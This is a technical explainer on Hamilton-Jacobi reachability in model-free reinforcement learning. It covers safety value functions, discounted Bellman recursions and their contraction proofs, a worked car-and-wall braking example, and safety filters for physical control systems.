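# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and safety value functions in model-free reinforcement learning

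## Safety constraints and the worst value along a trajectory

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still stay out of danger. The designer marks some states as forbidden, such as those in which a car overlaps a wall. The method then gives each state a value that measures the worst constraint violation ahead if the controller acts as well as possible from then on. The controller can avoid a violation if this value is zero or negative, but not if it is positive. Engineers first computed these values from a system's equations of motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys newer work that uses reinforcement learning to estimate them from samples of the system's behavior.

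Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grew out of differential games, in which two players steer one system with opposite aims. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classical theory adds up a running cost over time, whereas reachability analysis scores a whole trajectory by how well it avoids an obstacle or reaches a target. The paper lists five standard tasks of this kind. The avoid task, which is to stay out of the forbidden states the whole time, is the one that matters for safety.

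### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The controller picks an action a, the environment moves to a next state s' (by a fixed rule or at random), and the controller receives a reward r(s, a). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state either a single action or a probability for each action. Running a policy from a state s₀ produces a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, ....

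The goal is usually a high return, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards along the trajectory. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. The value function V_r^π(s) is the return from state s under policy π, and Q_r^π(s, a) is the return from s when the first action is a and π chooses all later actions.

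These values satisfy a recursive equation in which the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A learning algorithm can therefore use a single observed transition to move its estimate for s towards the right-hand side of that equation. Researchers call such a method model-free because it does not need the rule that produced the transition. A model-based method needs the equations of motion or a fitted substitute for them.

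### Soft and hard constraints

A constraint function h assigns each state a number that is positive if the state violates the constraint and at most zero otherwise. For obstacle avoidance, h can be minus the distance to the obstacle. The failure set is the set of all states with h(s) > 0. Many methods use a cost c instead. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses c(s) = max{h(s), 0}, which is zero unless the state violates the constraint.

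Most research on safe reinforcement learning has used a soft constraint. The policy maximises its return, subject to a limit l on the expected total cost:

E[c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …] ≤ l

A constraint on expected total cost permits violations when its limit l is positive. Suppose each step in the failure set costs 1, costs are undiscounted, and the limit is 10 per episode. A policy that spends ten steps of every episode in the failure set satisfies the constraint, as does one that avoids the failure set in 99 episodes out of 100 but spends 1,000 steps there in the remaining one. Discounting loosens the constraint further, because later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total. The expectation is usually also taken over starting states, so low costs from safe starting states can offset high costs from dangerous ones.

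A limit on the total is the natural constraint for something that accumulates, such as wear or fuel use, but a strange one for collisions. Zheng and colleagues also object that choosing the limit l takes engineering insight and that the best choice may differ from task to task.

A hard constraint requires h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t. Capping each step's cost at a positive number is not a hard constraint, because it still allows some violation.

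In principle, one can keep the cost and set the limit to zero. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a total cost of zero is equivalent to a cost of zero at every step. Let V_c^π(s) be the cost value function, the expected discounted sum of costs from s. Costs are never negative, so V_c^π(s) ≤ 0 only if V_c^π(s) is exactly 0. A neural network trained on samples will hardly ever output exactly 0, even where the true value is 0. It will output something like 0.0004 or 0.003.

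Defining a safe region by discounted cost requires a cutoff. In a small navigation task with hazards, Zheng and colleagues used V_c* ≤ 0.001, where V_c* is the cost value under the safest policy. But any positive cutoff can include states from which a violation is certain, if the violation comes late enough. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation of cost 1 at step 700 has a discounted cost of about 0.0009, which is below their cutoff.

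### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

A thousand near misses do not add up to a collision. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, put the general point this way: reinforcement learning normally accumulates rewards, while reachability depends on whether the system enters a set at all. The safety value function therefore keeps only the largest h along the trajectory. For deterministic transitions,

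V_h^π(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t), starting from s₀ = s and following π

Q_h^π(s, a) = the same maximum when the first action is a and π chooses the rest

V_h*(s) = min over all policies π of V_h^π(s)

Q_h*(s, a) = min over all policies π of Q_h^π(s, a)

The unstarred functions evaluate a particular policy. The feasible set of π is the set of states with V_h^π(s) ≤ 0, from which π never enters the failure set. If V_h^π(s) > 0, π enters the failure set at some point. The starred functions evaluate the state itself. If V_h*(s) > 0, every policy fails from s, so further training cannot help. The states with V_h*(s) ≤ 0 form the largest feasible set, which is the union of the feasible sets of all policies. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same definitions and sign convention.

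A policy's feasible set lies inside the largest feasible set, which lies inside the set of states that currently violate no constraint. From states in this last set but outside the largest feasible set, no policy can prevent a later violation.

Like V_c, the safety value function V_h separates safe from unsafe states at zero. But V_h can take any real value, and with a graded h it is usually well below zero deep inside the feasible set. An error of 0.5 in the estimate can misclassify only states whose true value is within 0.5 of zero. V_c* is zero throughout the feasible set, so an error of any size can misclassify any state there.

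This advantage depends on a constraint function with graded values. Yang and colleagues note that the reachability function makes good use of continuous signals such as distance, while cost value functions typically use a binary cost. If the designer can supply only a 0 or a 1 for each state, V_h* also assigns the same value to a state metres from a violation and a state centimetres from one. Definitions of h differ in the literature. Ganai and colleagues restrict h to non-negative numbers, so their feasible set is where V_h equals 0, and the problem with exact zeros returns.

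### A car and a wall

A car is at distance d from a wall, driving straight at it with speed v. It can coast or brake at up to 5 m/s². The state is (d, v), and h = −d, which is positive only if the car is past the surface of the wall.

The safest policy is to brake fully until the car stands still. Braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres. The distance to the wall shrinks until the car stops, so the largest h occurs at the stop, where d − v²/10 metres remain. Hence, for a car moving towards the wall,

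V_h*(d, v) = v²/10 − d

For a car that is stationary or rolling away, the worst moment is the present one and V_h* = −d.

| Distance | Speed | Stopping distance | h | V_h* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | −12 | −2 | feasible |
| 8 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | −8 | +2 | lost |
| 8 m | 8 m/s | 6.4 m | −8 | −1.6 | feasible |
| 12 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | −12 | +2.4 | lost |

In all four rows h is negative because the car has not hit the wall. At 10 m/s, the car 12 m away can stop with 2 m to spare, but the car 8 m away cannot avoid a crash. Its value is +2 because it would stop 2 m past the wall's position if the wall were not there. A real car would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Positive values therefore still rank the states where a crash is unavoidable, but on the scale of h rather than by damage.

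The function Q_h* shows how each action changes the value. If the car starts at 12 m and 10 m/s and coasts for a tenth of a second before braking, it reaches 11 m with its speed unchanged, and the value rises from −2 to −1. Coasting for another tenth of a second brings the value to 0, and a third brings it to +1. Full braking from the start keeps the value at −2 until the car stops. After a tenth of a second of braking, for example, the car is at 11.025 m and 9.5 m/s, so the value is 9.025 − 11.025 = −2. The cost value function V_c* would show none of this, because it is 0 at 12 m, at 11 m and at 50 m.

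Yang and colleagues use the same car with brakes twice as strong, so the formula becomes v²/20 − d. With these brakes, the state at 8 m and 10 m/s has a value of −3 and is feasible. The largest feasible set depends on the system and its limits, so an engineer cannot determine it from the position of the wall alone.

Their experiments also show how a controller can take a car from a safe state to one where a crash is unavoidable. They gave the car a reward that penalises braking and a controller that replans at every 0.1 s step, checking only that the car does not hit the wall within the next n steps. With small n, some trajectories that started inside the largest feasible set ended in a crash because the controller did not brake until the wall came within its horizon. With n = 10, the controller's feasible set nearly filled the largest one. A learned policy under the same ten-step check had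 a small feasible set after 10 training iterations and crashed from high speeds. After 10,000 iterations, its feasible set was close to that of the replanning controller. The car and the wall were the same throughout, so V_h* stayed fixed while V_h^π improved.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi inequality and its price

For the car, one line of school physics gives V_h*. Most systems have no such formula, and the classical method computes the function from a differential equation. Let the state move in continuous time according to ds/dt = f(s, a), and let V(s, t) be the largest h that the trajectory meets between time t and a final time T under the best choice of actions. Then V solves the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality:

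max{ h(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + min over a of ∇V(s, t) · f(s, a) } = 0, with V(s, T) = h(s)

The first term, h(s) − V(s, t), is the current violation minus the worst violation from now on. It cannot be positive, because the worst violation from now on is at least as large as the current one. In the second term, ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, ∇V is the slope of V in each state variable, and f(s, a) is the velocity of the state. Together they give the rate at which V changes along the trajectory when the controller picks the action that minimizes that rate. This term cannot be positive either, because the best action never increases V.

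At every state and time, the larger of the two terms is zero. If the worst moment still lies ahead, V exceeds h, so the second term must be zero and V stays constant along the safest path. If the worst moment is the present, V equals h and may fall afterward. Under the end condition, only the current violation counts at time T. In Ganai and colleagues' version, the second term also includes an opponent who controls disturbances such as wind and pushes V up.

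The car's V satisfies the equation. It does not depend on time, the first term is −v²/10, and the second is v + va/5, where a is the acceleration. Full braking (a = −5) makes the second term zero. Coasting (a = 0) makes it v, which at 10 m/s is the loss of one metre per tenth of a second.

A finite-horizon solution guarantees safety only up to time T. To guarantee safety indefinitely, one increases T until V stops changing, if it does. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) notes that the value function then needs a discount factor to avoid discontinuous or non-unique solutions.

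Computers solve the inequality on a grid. The standard procedure, described in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019), divides the state space into cells, starts with V equal to the constraint function in every cell, and steps backwards in time, updating each cell from the differences between its neighbours until the values converge. This gives a value for every state on the grid, including states that no controller has visited.

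The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, the car needs 100² = 10,000 cells. A system with six state variables needs 100⁶ = 10¹², so storing one copy of V at eight bytes per number takes 8 terabytes, and the solver has to sweep through the whole grid repeatedly. A rigid drone has twelve state variables (position, orientation and the rates of both), which makes 10²⁴ cells. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit for grid methods at six dimensions.

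Yang and colleagues cite techniques, including warm starts and adaptive grids, that update safe sets ten or more times faster than earlier methods. But with 100 grid points per axis, each added dimension multiplies the number of points by 100, so a tenfold speedup is not enough to add even one dimension.

*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor aboard the robot and is fast enough to recompute the value function inside the control loop, with hundreds of update steps per tick. This is an advance in speed, but the demonstration used a two-dimensional grid of 200 by 200 points. *Scalable Fixed-Point Framework for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2026) reports that a standard grid scheme with 128 points became infeasible from three dimensions up. That threshold probably reflects the particular set-up,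 since 128 points on each of three axes make only about two million cells, but the number of cells does grow exponentially with dimension.

Some methods avoid the grid's exponential growth with state dimension by exploiting special structure, for instance by splitting a system into parts that barely interact. These methods still need the equations of motion. Learning from samples requires neither the equations nor a grid, but the solution is only approximate.

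### What the sign permits one to conclude

If there are no disturbances, inferring from V whether a state is safe hardly needs a proof. If an adversary can disturb the system, the inference requires a theorem. Researchers call results of this type level set theorems, after the set of states where V is zero.

Away from zero there is no difficulty. Hirsch and colleagues derive the two conclusions directly from the definition of the value. If V < 0, then for every strategy of the disturbance the controller has a reply that keeps h below zero throughout. If V > 0, the disturbance has a strategy that forces a violation against every control. (They write the signs the other way round, with positive for success.)

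The textbook versions of the level set theorems are wrong in places when the value is exactly zero. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) identify two conditions that earlier statements overlooked, one of them in the canonical 2005 paper by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin.

The first condition is convexity, which means that if the disturbance can give the system either of two velocities, it can also give it any velocity in between. The counterexample is a point that drifts steadily towards a one-point obstacle while both players push it sideways. The controller can push with any strength from −1 to +1, but the disturbance only with exactly −1 or +1. If the point starts directly in line with the obstacle, V is 0, and the old theorem wrongly implies that the disturbance can force a hit. Because the disturbance has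 no neutral push, it must at some moment move the point slightly to one side, and from then on the controller can push the same way so that the point misses the obstacle. A point that starts on the obstacle also has V = 0 but has already failed, so V = 0 is compatible with both safety and failure.

The second condition is that an obstacle must include its own boundary, while a target that the controller wants to reach must exclude its boundary. If both conditions hold, then under the corrected theorem for games of fixed length, a state is safe if V < 0 and unsafe if V ≥ 0, in the sign convention used for the car. The largest feasible set, however, also includes states where V_h* = 0, so a car that stops with its bumper touching the wall is feasible by that definition but unsafe under the theorem.

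Hirsch and colleagues write that none of this should be of immediate concern to practitioners, and that seems right. The disputed states have a value of exactly zero, so any sensible margin excludes them. Approximation error is a much larger worry, because the theorems apply to the exact value function, not to an estimate of it. For the car at 12 m and 10 m/s, an estimate of −2 doesn't certify the state without an error bound, though a guarantee that the estimate is within 1 m of the true value would be enough.

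## The discounted Bellman equation and the error it brings

Nobody can read V_h* off a trajectory, because a safe trajectory never ends and its largest h may still lie ahead. A learning algorithm therefore needs an equation that ties the value of a state to the value of the next one, as the recursion for returns does. To get it, split the trajectory into the present state and the rest:

max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t) = max{ h(s₀), max over t ≥ 1 of h(s_t) }

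No action can change h(s₀), so the safest policy minimises the second term. The smallest value this term can take is the lowest V_h* among the states one step away. With deterministic transitions,

V_h*(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V_h*(s') }

For the car 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, h is −12 and full braking leads to a state with value −2. The right-hand side is max{−12, −2} = −2, which matches the formula from school physics.

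### Too many solutions

V_h* solves this equation, but so do other functions. Suppose a car stands still 12 m from the wall and can only stay there. Its next state is its present state, so the equation becomes V = max{−12, V}. The true value is −12, but every larger number also solves the equation. The constant function V = C is also a solution whenever C is at least as large as h(s) in every state, since max{h(s), C} = C.

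The usual way to solve such an equation is value iteration, which puts a guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. This works if the first guess is V = h, as it is in the grid solvers. After n rounds the guess equals the worst h within the next n steps under the best actions, so it rises to V_h*. If the first guess is too high, however, it may never come down, because states that lead back to one another can preserve the error. A neural network starts from arbitrary values and errs in both directions while it trains, so some of its estimates will be too high.

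The undiscounted Bellman update is not a contraction. An update is a contraction if each round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1, where distance means their largest difference at any state. The equation then has only one solution, and iteration converges to it from any starting guess. The undiscounted update never moves two guesses further apart, but it keeps the constants C and C + 1 exactly 1 apart forever. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that the lack of contraction removes the convergence guarantees on which much of standard reinforcement learning theory rests.

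### Two ways to discount a maximum

Discounting makes the Bellman operator for ordinary returns a contraction, and it can do the same for a maximum. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) rewrote the reachability problem as a discounted one whose numerical solution is the only fixed point of a contraction. They tested it on a double integrator (a point mass that a force pushes along a line) and on pursuit-evasion games. Ganai and colleagues class the work as model-based and report that its largest system has three state variables. According to Solanki and colleagues, the formulation recovers the true reachable set only in the limit of no discounting.

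The simplest way to discount is to multiply the future by γ:

V(s) = max{ h(s), γ min over a of V(s') }  (scaled recursion)

The solution of the scaled recursion is the largest value of γ^t h(s_t) along the trajectory, under the policy that makes this maximum smallest. Since γ^t is positive, it never changes the sign of h, so a state from which every policy fails keeps a positive value. But if h stays negative forever, γ^t h(s_t) rises towards 0 as t grows, so the value of the state is 0 however large its margin. For the parked car, the equation becomes V = max{−12, γV}, whose only solution is V = 0. A car parked 50 m away also gets 0. The scaled recursion therefore loses what made V_h more useful than the cost value function, which was that V_h is well below zero deep inside the feasible set.

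Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a form that keeps the margins, the discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of V(s') }

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends at the current state and the score is the present h. Otherwise, the score is the larger of the present h and the value of the next state. At γ = 0 the equation gives V = h, and as γ approaches 1 it approaches the undiscounted equation. For the parked car, V = −12 is the only solution to the discounted equation.

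### The proof of contraction

The proof rests on one inequality. For any numbers h, a and b,

|max(h, a) − max(h, b)| ≤ |a − b|

because moving a to b shifts the maximum by at most the same distance. Let V₁ and V₂ be two guesses that differ by at most δ at any state. Then:

1. Their minima over the next states, min V₁(s') and min V₂(s'), differ by at most δ.
2. By the inequality, taking the maximum with h(s) does not increase this difference.
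3. The factor γ shrinks it to at most γδ, and the term (1 − γ)h(s) is the same for both guesses and cancels.

Applying the safety Bellman equation once thus reduces the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous value. The same argument covers the scaled recursion, where γ multiplies the minimum before the comparison with h. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, each recursion has a unique solution, and after n rounds the error is at most γⁿ times that of the initial guess. The argument also holds when a fixed policy replaces the minimum over actions, so the equation for each policy has a unique solution, the discounted version of V_h^π.

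To learn from samples, an algorithm works with state-action values. For each observed transition from s to s' under action a, it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a' of Q(s', a') } − Q(s, a) ]

where α is a small step size. With a neural network, the bracket becomes an error whose square the training reduces. The update has the same shape as ordinary Q-learning, except that a minimum replaces the maximum over actions and the target combines h and the next value by a maximum instead of a sum. It uses only the observed s, a, s' and h(s), so it needs no equations of motion.

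The 2019 paper is the earliest model-free entry in Ganai and colleagues' table of methods. Its largest system has deterministic transitions and 18 state variables, three times the practical limit of grid methods. The algorithm could run on a system of that size, but no grid solution exists to compare the learned values with.

### How a certain crash comes to look safe

The contraction has a price. Let h = −1 now and for the next k − 1 steps, and let an unavoidable violation of size M follow at step k. At the violation itself V = M. One step earlier, V = (1 − γ)(−1) + γM = −1 + (1 + M)γ. Each further step back multiplies the distance from −1 by another γ, so

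V = −1 + (1 + M) γ^k

The true value is M at every one of these steps. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted value falls below zero once γ^k is less than one half, which happens at k = 69. A state 69 or more steps before the violation therefore looks safe, even though no policy can avoid the violation from there. The violation's duration makes no difference, because the maximum retains even a single-step violation. A larger violation can be detected from more steps away, but this distance grows slowly with M. With M = 10, the value turns negative at 239 steps.

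The discounted solution never lies above V_h*. The discounted right-hand side averages max{h, min V(s')} with h, and since h is never larger than that maximum, the average cannot exceed the undiscounted right-hand side. If value iteration for the discounted equation starts at V_h*, the first round can therefore only lower the guess, and no later round can raise it, so the iteration converges to a solution at or below V_h* everywhere. A state with a positive discounted value is certainly lost, but one with a negative value may be lost too. For a safety method, an estimate that sometimes rejects a safe state would be preferable.

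In the car example, stopping from 10 m/s takes 10 m, or 20 steps of 0.1 s under full braking. Working back from standstill with γ = 0.99 gives V = 9.31 − d instead of the true 10 − d. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 9.8 m from the wall, will hit it whatever the driver does, but its discounted value is −0.49, which wrongly classifies the state as safe.

### Raising the discount factor

The obvious remedy is to move the discount factor closer to 1. The next table shows how this affects the two examples and how many rounds value iteration needs, by the contraction bound, to shrink an initial error by a factor of 10,000.

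| γ | Steps at which the violation with M = 1 looks safe | Apparent stopping distance at 10 m/s (true: 10 m) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.24 m | 88 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 9.31 m | 917 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 9.93 m | 9,206 |

Each tenfold cut in 1 − γ moves the blind range about ten times farther out and requires about ten times as many rounds. It also makes the result more sensitive to errors in the updates, which are unavoidable with a neural network. If every update is off by up to ε, the contraction argument bounds the final error only by ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε at 0.999. Raising γ therefore reduces the error from discounting but weakens the guarantee against approximation error, and the equation does not determine the best balance.

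A common-sense compromise is to start training with a moderate γ and raise it in stages. The discounted solution rises with γ, so each stage starts from a function below its new goal, and even the undiscounted iteration converges from below. The early stages converge quickly. The late ones still contract slowly, and if the network overshoots there, the equation does little to bring it back down. A designer who wants to avoid a γ near 1 can accept only states with V below some negative cutoff instead of 0. With h = −1, M = 1 and γ = 0.99, a cutoff of −0.9 would catch the violation up to 298 steps ahead, but it would also reject every safe state with a margin under 0.9.

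The discount factor applies per step, not per second. At 0.1 s per step, the 69 steps give 6.9 seconds of warning, which is ample for a car that stops in two seconds. At 0.01 s per step, they give only 0.69 seconds, which is too little. El-Hajj and colleagues point out that shorter steps reproduce continuous motion better but, if the discount per second is fixed instead, make each round of value iteration contract less.

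### Exact signs from an ordinary sum of costs

Three papers from 2026 try to keep the contraction without giving up the exact safe set. Solanki and colleagues do it by returning to a sum. They define a travel cost that is zero outside a target set and negative inside it, and add it up along the trajectory with a discount rate λ per unit of time. For safety, with the sign turned round so that c is positive inside the failure set and zero elsewhere, one step of their recursion reads

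V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ V(s') },  with γ = e^(−λσ) for a step of length σ

This is the usual recursion for the cost value function. In the experiments, the cost grows with depth inside the target, as c = max{h, 0} does.

The link to Hamilton-Jacobi theory is new. The paper proves that, with or without discounting, the value is negative at exactly the states from which the system can reach the target within the horizon, and zero everywhere else. It also proves that this value function is the only bounded solution (in the weak sense that allows for kinks) of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and that the solutions of the step-by-step recursion converge to it as the step shrinks. The proofs assume deterministic motion that varies smoothly with the state, a closed and bounded set of controls, a bounded continuous cost and an open target set. They cover reaching a target, and according to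 the paper, avoidance follows if the controller maximises instead of minimising. The condition on the cost must then change too. Reaching requires only that some action in the target has a nonzero cost, but avoidance requires this of every action in the failure set, because otherwise the controller could stay there without incurring any cost.

The tests used the double integrator, with two state variables and a disc as the target. On a 201 by 201 grid, the learned values differed from a numerical solution by 0.0215 on average and by 0.1006 at worst. Training losses fell in runs with four and six state variables, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known solution. In a sweep over discount rates, stronger discounting made the loss fall faster but changed the function the network was learning.

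The experiments also show why an exact theorem about signs may not help much in practice. The value is flat at zero outside the reachable region, so the boundary could not be extracted from it. The contour from the classical method had to be overlaid to check that the values inside it were negative. A learned function with a mean error of 0.02 therefore needs a cutoff, just as the cost value function does.

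### An exact operator that keeps the maximum

El-Hajj and colleagues keep the maximum over time and discount it directly. They start from a value function that Choi and colleagues had introduced in 2021 in work on control barrier functions, and supply the recursion it lacked. Converted to avoidance and to the sign convention used here, it is

V(s) = min over controls of max{ largest e^(−λr) h(s_r) for r from 0 to σ, e^(−λσ) V(s_σ) }

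where s_r is the state after r seconds. The first term scans the motion within a step, so that it also registers a thin obstacle which the system crosses between two decisions. If one looks only at the start of each step, what remains is the scaled recursion, max{h, γ min V(s')}.

The paper proves that this operator is a contraction with factor e^(−λσ), using the inequality above with minimum in place of maximum. It also proves that the operator's only fixed point is the discounted value function, which solves the matching Hamilton-Jacobi inequality and has the correct sign for every discount rate. The assumptions are much like those for the travel cost. The dynamics must be deterministic, time-invariant and smooth, the control set closed and bounded, and h bounded and continuous. The proofs again cover the reach case, and the avoid case is described in the paper as entirely analogous.

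This holds for the signs, but over an infinite horizon the margins vanish because discounting scales future values toward 0. The value is 0 everywhere in the largest feasible set and positive outside it, so only the strict test V > 0 separates the two. The next table compares the recursions for γ = 0.99 and a state with h = −1. In the last two columns, an unavoidable violation of size 1 lasts for a single step.

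| Recursion | Safe for ever | Violation in 69 steps | Violation in 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount (true value) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Safety Bellman equation (2019) | −1 | −0.0003 | −0.90 |
| Scaled recursion | 0 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Sum of costs | 0 | +0.50 | +0.05 |

At 300 steps the last two rows still have the right sign, but a network has to distinguish 0.05 from 0 to use it. The 2019 equation has the wrong sign there, but it keeps a usable scale among safe states, so a policy or safety filter can tell a comfortable state from a marginal one. Discounting weakens the signal of distant danger in every row, and the choice of recursion determines only which side of zero that signal falls on.

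The experiments covered the double integrator and a Dubins car, a vehicle with three state variables, constant speed and a limited turning rate. The double integrator can reach the target from everywhere given unlimited time, so there was no boundary to compare. For the Dubins car, which had to avoid a disc, the learned zero contour lay close to the contour from a standard solver run over a long horizon. This supports the theorem, but the agreement may depend on careful training, because the exact value is flat at 0 on the safe side and small network errors decide where a contour appears.

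Training also took a lot of computation. The double integrator took 200,000 training steps with 16,384 sampled states each, about 3.3 billion states for a problem that a grid of 40,000 points handles well. The procedure also used the known equations of motion to simulate every candidate control from every sampled state, and the paper says it is more precisely approximate dynamic programming than reinforcement learning. The paper leaves open whether the procedure must converge. The exact operator is a contraction, but each round also fits a network to the result, and the two steps together need not be a contraction.

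### One value for the task and for safety

Both of those recursions say whether a state is safe and leave the task to something else. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put the reward and the constraint into one value function, which the policy maximises. Leaving out the adversarial disturbance that the paper includes, and writing it for deterministic transitions with h positive for a violation, the equation is

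Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), −K h(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + max over a' of Q(s', a'), −K Q_h^π(s, a) }

Here Q_h^π is the safety value of the current policy π under the 2019 equation, π picks the action with the highest Q, and K is a positive scaling constant. If the term with the reward is the smaller one in both minima, the right-hand side becomes r + γ max Q(s', a'), the ordinary equation for a task without constraints. If an action leads towards a violation, Q_h^π is positive there and −K Q_h^π is negative. The minimum then caps the action's value, however large the reward, so the policy prefers another action.

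The constant K is needed because returns and safety margins have different scales. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100. If K were 1, a safe state with a margin of 0.1 would cap them at 0.1, and training would optimize little except the margin. The convergence theorem requires K to be at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ), where R is the largest reward and δ is the smallest margin that any admissible safe policy leaves. For R = 1 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 1,010 at γ = 0.99 and 10,010 at γ = 0.999, so raising γ to reduce the discounting error increases the required K about tenfold. If the smallest margin is zero, no finite K is enough, although the loss of return can still approach zero as K grows.

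Q depends on the policy's safety value, which in turn depends on Q through the policy. If either is held fixed, the update of the other is a contraction. The combined update may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can switch the best action and make the safety value jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value with large steps and Q with much smaller ones, so that the safety value can settle before Q changes much. For finite sets of states and actions, they prove that Q then converges to a function whose policy never leaves the largest feasible set and earns the highest return possible inside it.

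The theorem assumes bounded estimates, unbiased update targets, a K above the threshold, and a learning process that ends up close to the set of safe solutions. Most importantly here, it also requires that actions leaving the largest feasible set have a safety value on the unsafe side of zero by a fixed amount. But the paper computes this value with the discounted equation, and with γ = 0.99, an action that makes a violation unavoidable can get a value on the safe side if the violation happens 69 or more steps later. The condition then fails, and no choice of K can fix it, because multiplying by K never changes the value's sign. The guarantee therefore needs a γ high enough for the slowest unavoidable failure in the system. Unbiased targets are also hard to obtain when transitions are random, because the average of a maximum over sampled next states is generally larger than the maximum taken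 with the average of their values.

The experiments are larger than those in the other two papers. A neural version, JointSAC, learned eleven simulated control tasks, including an inverted pendulum, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant. In the standard versions of these tasks, observations have 4 dimensions for the pendulum, 11 for the hopper and 17 for the walker. An adversary disturbed the robot throughout. Across 1,500 test episodes per task, from five training runs, JointSAC's mean cost rounded to 0.00 on seven tasks and was at most 0.03 on the other four.

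A safety filter, which lets a task policy act until the safety value triggers an intervention, also kept its mean cost at or below 0.05 on nine of the eleven tasks, but JointSAC earned more reward on ten. On the hopper, JointSAC scored 3,267 and the filter scored 1,170. A method with soft constraints earned more than JointSAC on five tasks. On the pendulum, the gain was less than one point and the mean cost was also zero, but on the other four tasks the extra reward came with a higher cost. On the two-legged walker, for example, one such method scored 3,963 to JointSAC's 2,870 and had a mean cost of 0.25.

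These results fit the theory but don't test its weak point. Eight of the eleven tasks limit the robot's speed, and a robot that is about to exceed the limit usually does so within a few steps, well within the range where discounting gets the sign right. The paper also concedes that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee and that K was tuned by hand, to the highest value at which training still worked.

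## Using the feasible set when transitions are deterministic

A policy that only minimises V_h keeps the car from hitting the wall but does not pursue a task, so a designer has to combine the safety value with a task objective. With deterministic transitions, there are two common ways to do this. A safety filter leaves the task policy unchanged and overrides individual actions while the system runs. Constrained training produces a single policy that maximises reward subject to V_h ≤ 0.

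### Overruling unsafe actions

A filter needs a task policy, a safe policy and an estimate of Q_h under the safe policy. At each step the task policy proposes an action a. The filter executes it if

Q_h(s, a) ≤ −m

and otherwise executes the safe policy's action. The margin m is zero or positive and has the units of h. Researchers also call this scheme shielding or, as Ganai and colleagues note, the least restrictive control law, since the task policy keeps control until one of its actions breaks the condition.

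Suppose the car is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s. It needs 10 m to stop, so V_h* = −0.5. The task policy outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s² for one step of 0.1 s. The car would cover 1.015 m, leaving it 9.485 m from the wall at 10.3 m/s, and it would then need 10.609 m to stop. The value of this action is 10.609 − 9.485 ≈ +1.12, so with m = 0 the filter rejects it and brakes. Full braking leaves the car 9.525 m from the wall at 9.5 m/s, which gives a value of 9.025 − 9.525 = −0.5. The filter would also reject coasting, which has a value of +0.5.

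The filter has to check the proposed action as well as the state. In continuous time, the controller can wait until the state reaches the boundary of the feasible set and switch there. But with steps of 0.1 s, a filter that checked only the current value, V_h* = −0.5, would let the car accelerate, and at the next step it would be too late to brake.

If Q_h* is exact and the car starts in the largest feasible set, a filter with m = 0 keeps it there forever. Any action the filter accepts has Q_h* ≤ 0. If the filter rejects an action, it substitutes the safest one, whose Q_h* equals V_h*(s), which is at most zero because s is feasible. In both cases the next state is feasible, so the same argument applies at every later step.

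The filter can still make the ride rough. If the car starts at 10 m/s with 12 m left and the task policy always accelerates, the first proposed action has a value of −0.38 and passes. The second has a value of +1.30, so the filter brakes and keeps braking for 1.7 seconds. It lets the car accelerate again only at 1.8 m/s, with 0.7 m left.

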